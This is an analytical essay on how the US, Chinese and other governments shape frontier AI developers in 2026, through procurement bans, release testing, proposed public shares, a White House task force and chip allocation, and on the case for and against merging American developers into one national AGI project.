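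Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But a developer with millions of other customers can survive without the Pentagon. Anthropic's run rate still grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, and it took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

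Anthropic might not survive without its suppliers. When Hegseth announced the ban in February, he said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and provide much of Anthropic's computing power. If the government had enforced the ban as Hegseth described it, Anthropic could have lost most of its chips. The formal designations were narrower, but the episode suggests that a government could remove a developer from the frontier without owning it or merging it with another company.

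The dispute also showed other developers what could happen to them if they refused. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that the California judge found officials had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so it apparently could not replace them immediately.

Around the same time, Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, predicted that the industry would provoke nationalization if it took people's office jobs and refused to help the military.

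### Control over releases

On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets the government test the most advanced models for security risks before their release. Taking part is voluntary, according to Newsday (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the government had shortened the testing period from 90 days to 30.

The government also had stronger ways to delay a release. It placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and lifted them at the end of June after negotiations. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners that officials had approved, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026).

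Delays like these could determine which company appears to lead. At the recent pace, three months of progress adds about 3.5 ECI points, which is more than the margin by which most new leaders overtook the previous one. But a company can usually keep using a delayed model internally, so it would lose sales before it lost its technical lead.

### Public shares in AI companies

Altman first suggested a government stake in OpenAI in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. By July 2026 the proposal was for every leading American developer to put 5% of its shares into a public fund modeled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays dividends to residents. The talks were still "conceptual" and the plan might need an act of Congress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a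 five percent stake*.

At the valuations investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn, a 5% stake in each would be worth about $138 billion in total. A fund without voting rights would have little control over the companies, but the government would have a new reason to care about their profits. If two developers merged and the reduced competition made them worth $200 billion more together, a 5% stake would gain $10 billion. In a slump, the stake could instead work against consolidation, because a government that owned shares might rescue a developer that would otherwise fail.

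Kalash warns that a government that owns shares in a company may become less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. He suggests putting the shares in a fund that has limited or no voting rights and is separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

In June, Bernie Sanders planned a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would receive the returns. With half the votes in every leading developer, the government could probably make them share research, divide the work or combine, although the bill itself would not merge any companies. At Anthropic, Congress would also have to deal with the founders' voting majority.

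### The accord, the task force and the new Congress

On 29 September, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from hacking systems in unintended ways. The accord appears to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes.

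Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission enforces merger law, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who has publicly defended the blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The task force could therefore help the government coordinate what it buys from a developer with how it regulates that developer.

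The Super Intelligence Force's agenda so far does not include reducing the number of AI developers. At its first meeting, the force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its charter also warns against regulation that would stifle competition, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

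Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau and colleagues. If Trump vetoed an AI law, they would need votes from about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override him. The Democrats' leading proposals include safety standards, continuous independent testing and mandatory incident reporting, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

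Such rules could reduce the number of developers indirectly. If complying cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.1% of its October run rate, while a developer with $1 billion of revenue would pay 10%. Sanders has also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. If it worked, it would stop the leading American developers at the same level and let the others catch up.

The government can also influence the industry without a new law. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. In November Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did so within days.

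### China

Chinese state investors have supported several developers at once. In January 2025 they created a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. That March, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu separately put money into Zhipu, the developer now called Z.ai. When cities compete to attract AI companies, the country tends to end up with more of them. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI and computing power. His question suggests he saw some duplication as wasteful, but he did not call for developers to merge.

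Beijing also influences who gets chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. Reuters reported two months later that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. In January 2026, according to Reuters, Beijing let ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent order Nvidia's H200 while other companies waited. Those chips had not shipped by May. If they had, the approvals would have helped the largest companies most. Beijing could therefore reduce the number of leading developers by allocating chips, without ordering a merger.

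Government direction can also slow a developer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that technical problems then delayed the model.

Chinese officials also restrict the movement of staff and companies. In early 2025 they advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, according to The Information. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, Beijing reviewed the deal and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it. These measures keep Americans from acquiring knowledge and companies, but they don't combine Chinese developers.

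The Chinese government has tried choosing AI leaders before. In 2017 its science ministry made Baidu responsible for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and the speech company iFlytek for voice technology. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, later became leading developers without any such role. Their success gives the government reason to doubt that it could pick the right company now. It could still change its mind, as it did when it reunited two train makers it had split, but it already owned both of those companies.

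### Other countries' champions

In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build national AI models with public support, and planned to eliminate teams until two remained. It dropped two in January 2026, including one led by Naver, the country's largest search company. Eliminated companies can continue with their own money.

Most other governments are trying to create a first strong developer rather than choose between several. Kalash reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public funding and computing power. The European Union is paying for large AI data centres, and Gulf states are investing through their sovereign wealth funds. These efforts could add developers, but none has yet produced a rival to the American and Chinese leaders.

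### The case for one American project

In his 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading laboratories would agree, under pressure, to join a national effort with the cloud companies, and that the main researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect the government to seize companies outright. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that a private chief executive should not command a technology with so much military power.

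The US government has become more involved since then, as he predicted, but it has worked with several companies separately. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because his deadline has not yet passed.

In a 2024 research note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined whether there should be one Western AGI project. A merged project would have more compute for its largest experiments. It would also end the race between American companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to release models sooner.

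A single project could also be easier to protect. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance a year of losing their best model's weights to spies. The chance that at least one loses them is 41%, compared with 10% for a single, equally secure project. But spies would probably try harder to steal from the only project, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could also give several companies the same protection it would give a single project.

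The effect on the race with China is harder to predict, because China might merge its own developers or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

### Objections to state control

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. With no competitor, it would have less reason to sell its best models, and few outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could. A small group might then use the technology to seize power.

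A government could limit the project by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by restricting the project's political spending. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because the project would no longer lose out to competitors if it broke them. They would change their minds if they learned that only a single project could be made secure, that China could not speed up in response, or that loss of control over AI was much more likely than they think.

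They also suggest compromises. A central project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. Or the law could require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. That would limit how far ahead the leader could get without ending competition.

Adam Thierer objects to government ownership of any size. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets reveal which ideas work, while officials with shares in AI would have to decide which firms and methods deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His objection is convincing against a single project, which would have to abandon some research that separate companies would have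 tried, but less so against a 5% nonvoting stake, which would leave the companies to choose their own methods.

### Whether merging would widen the lead

A merger of all the leading American developers would leave the country with one leading developer. It is less certain that this developer would pull further ahead of China. Suppose the best American developer starts with twice the effective compute of the best Chinese one, and both triple their effective compute each year. The next table shows the gap two years later. Each row after the first adds a change to the row above it.

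| Change | American effective compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| No merger | 2 |
| Five equal American developers pool their compute | 10 |
| The American project grows only twofold a year because of bureaucracy and departures | 4.4 |
| China pools four equal developers without slowing down | 1.1 |
| The American project also makes no progress in its first six months | 0.8 |

These numbers are invented, and the fivefold gain is generous because developers need many of their chips to serve customers. China might also lose time in a merger, and might gain less from pooling chips because it has fewer advanced ones. But the example shows how ordinary delays and a response from China could cancel even a large gain in compute.

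The few relevant cases suggest that combining resources is slow to produce results. Google's merged laboratories took almost two years to reach first place, and xAI has not taken the lead with SpaceX's chips. The Manhattan Project moved much faster, but it had wartime urgency and the Army's money.

The table also ignores copying. With a catch-up rate, σ, of 0.5 a year and no feedback, a tenfold lead would shrink to 2.3-fold in two years. If better security halved the catch-up rate, the lead would still be fourfold. Security could therefore matter nearly as much as the pooled chips, and the government can improve it without merging developers.
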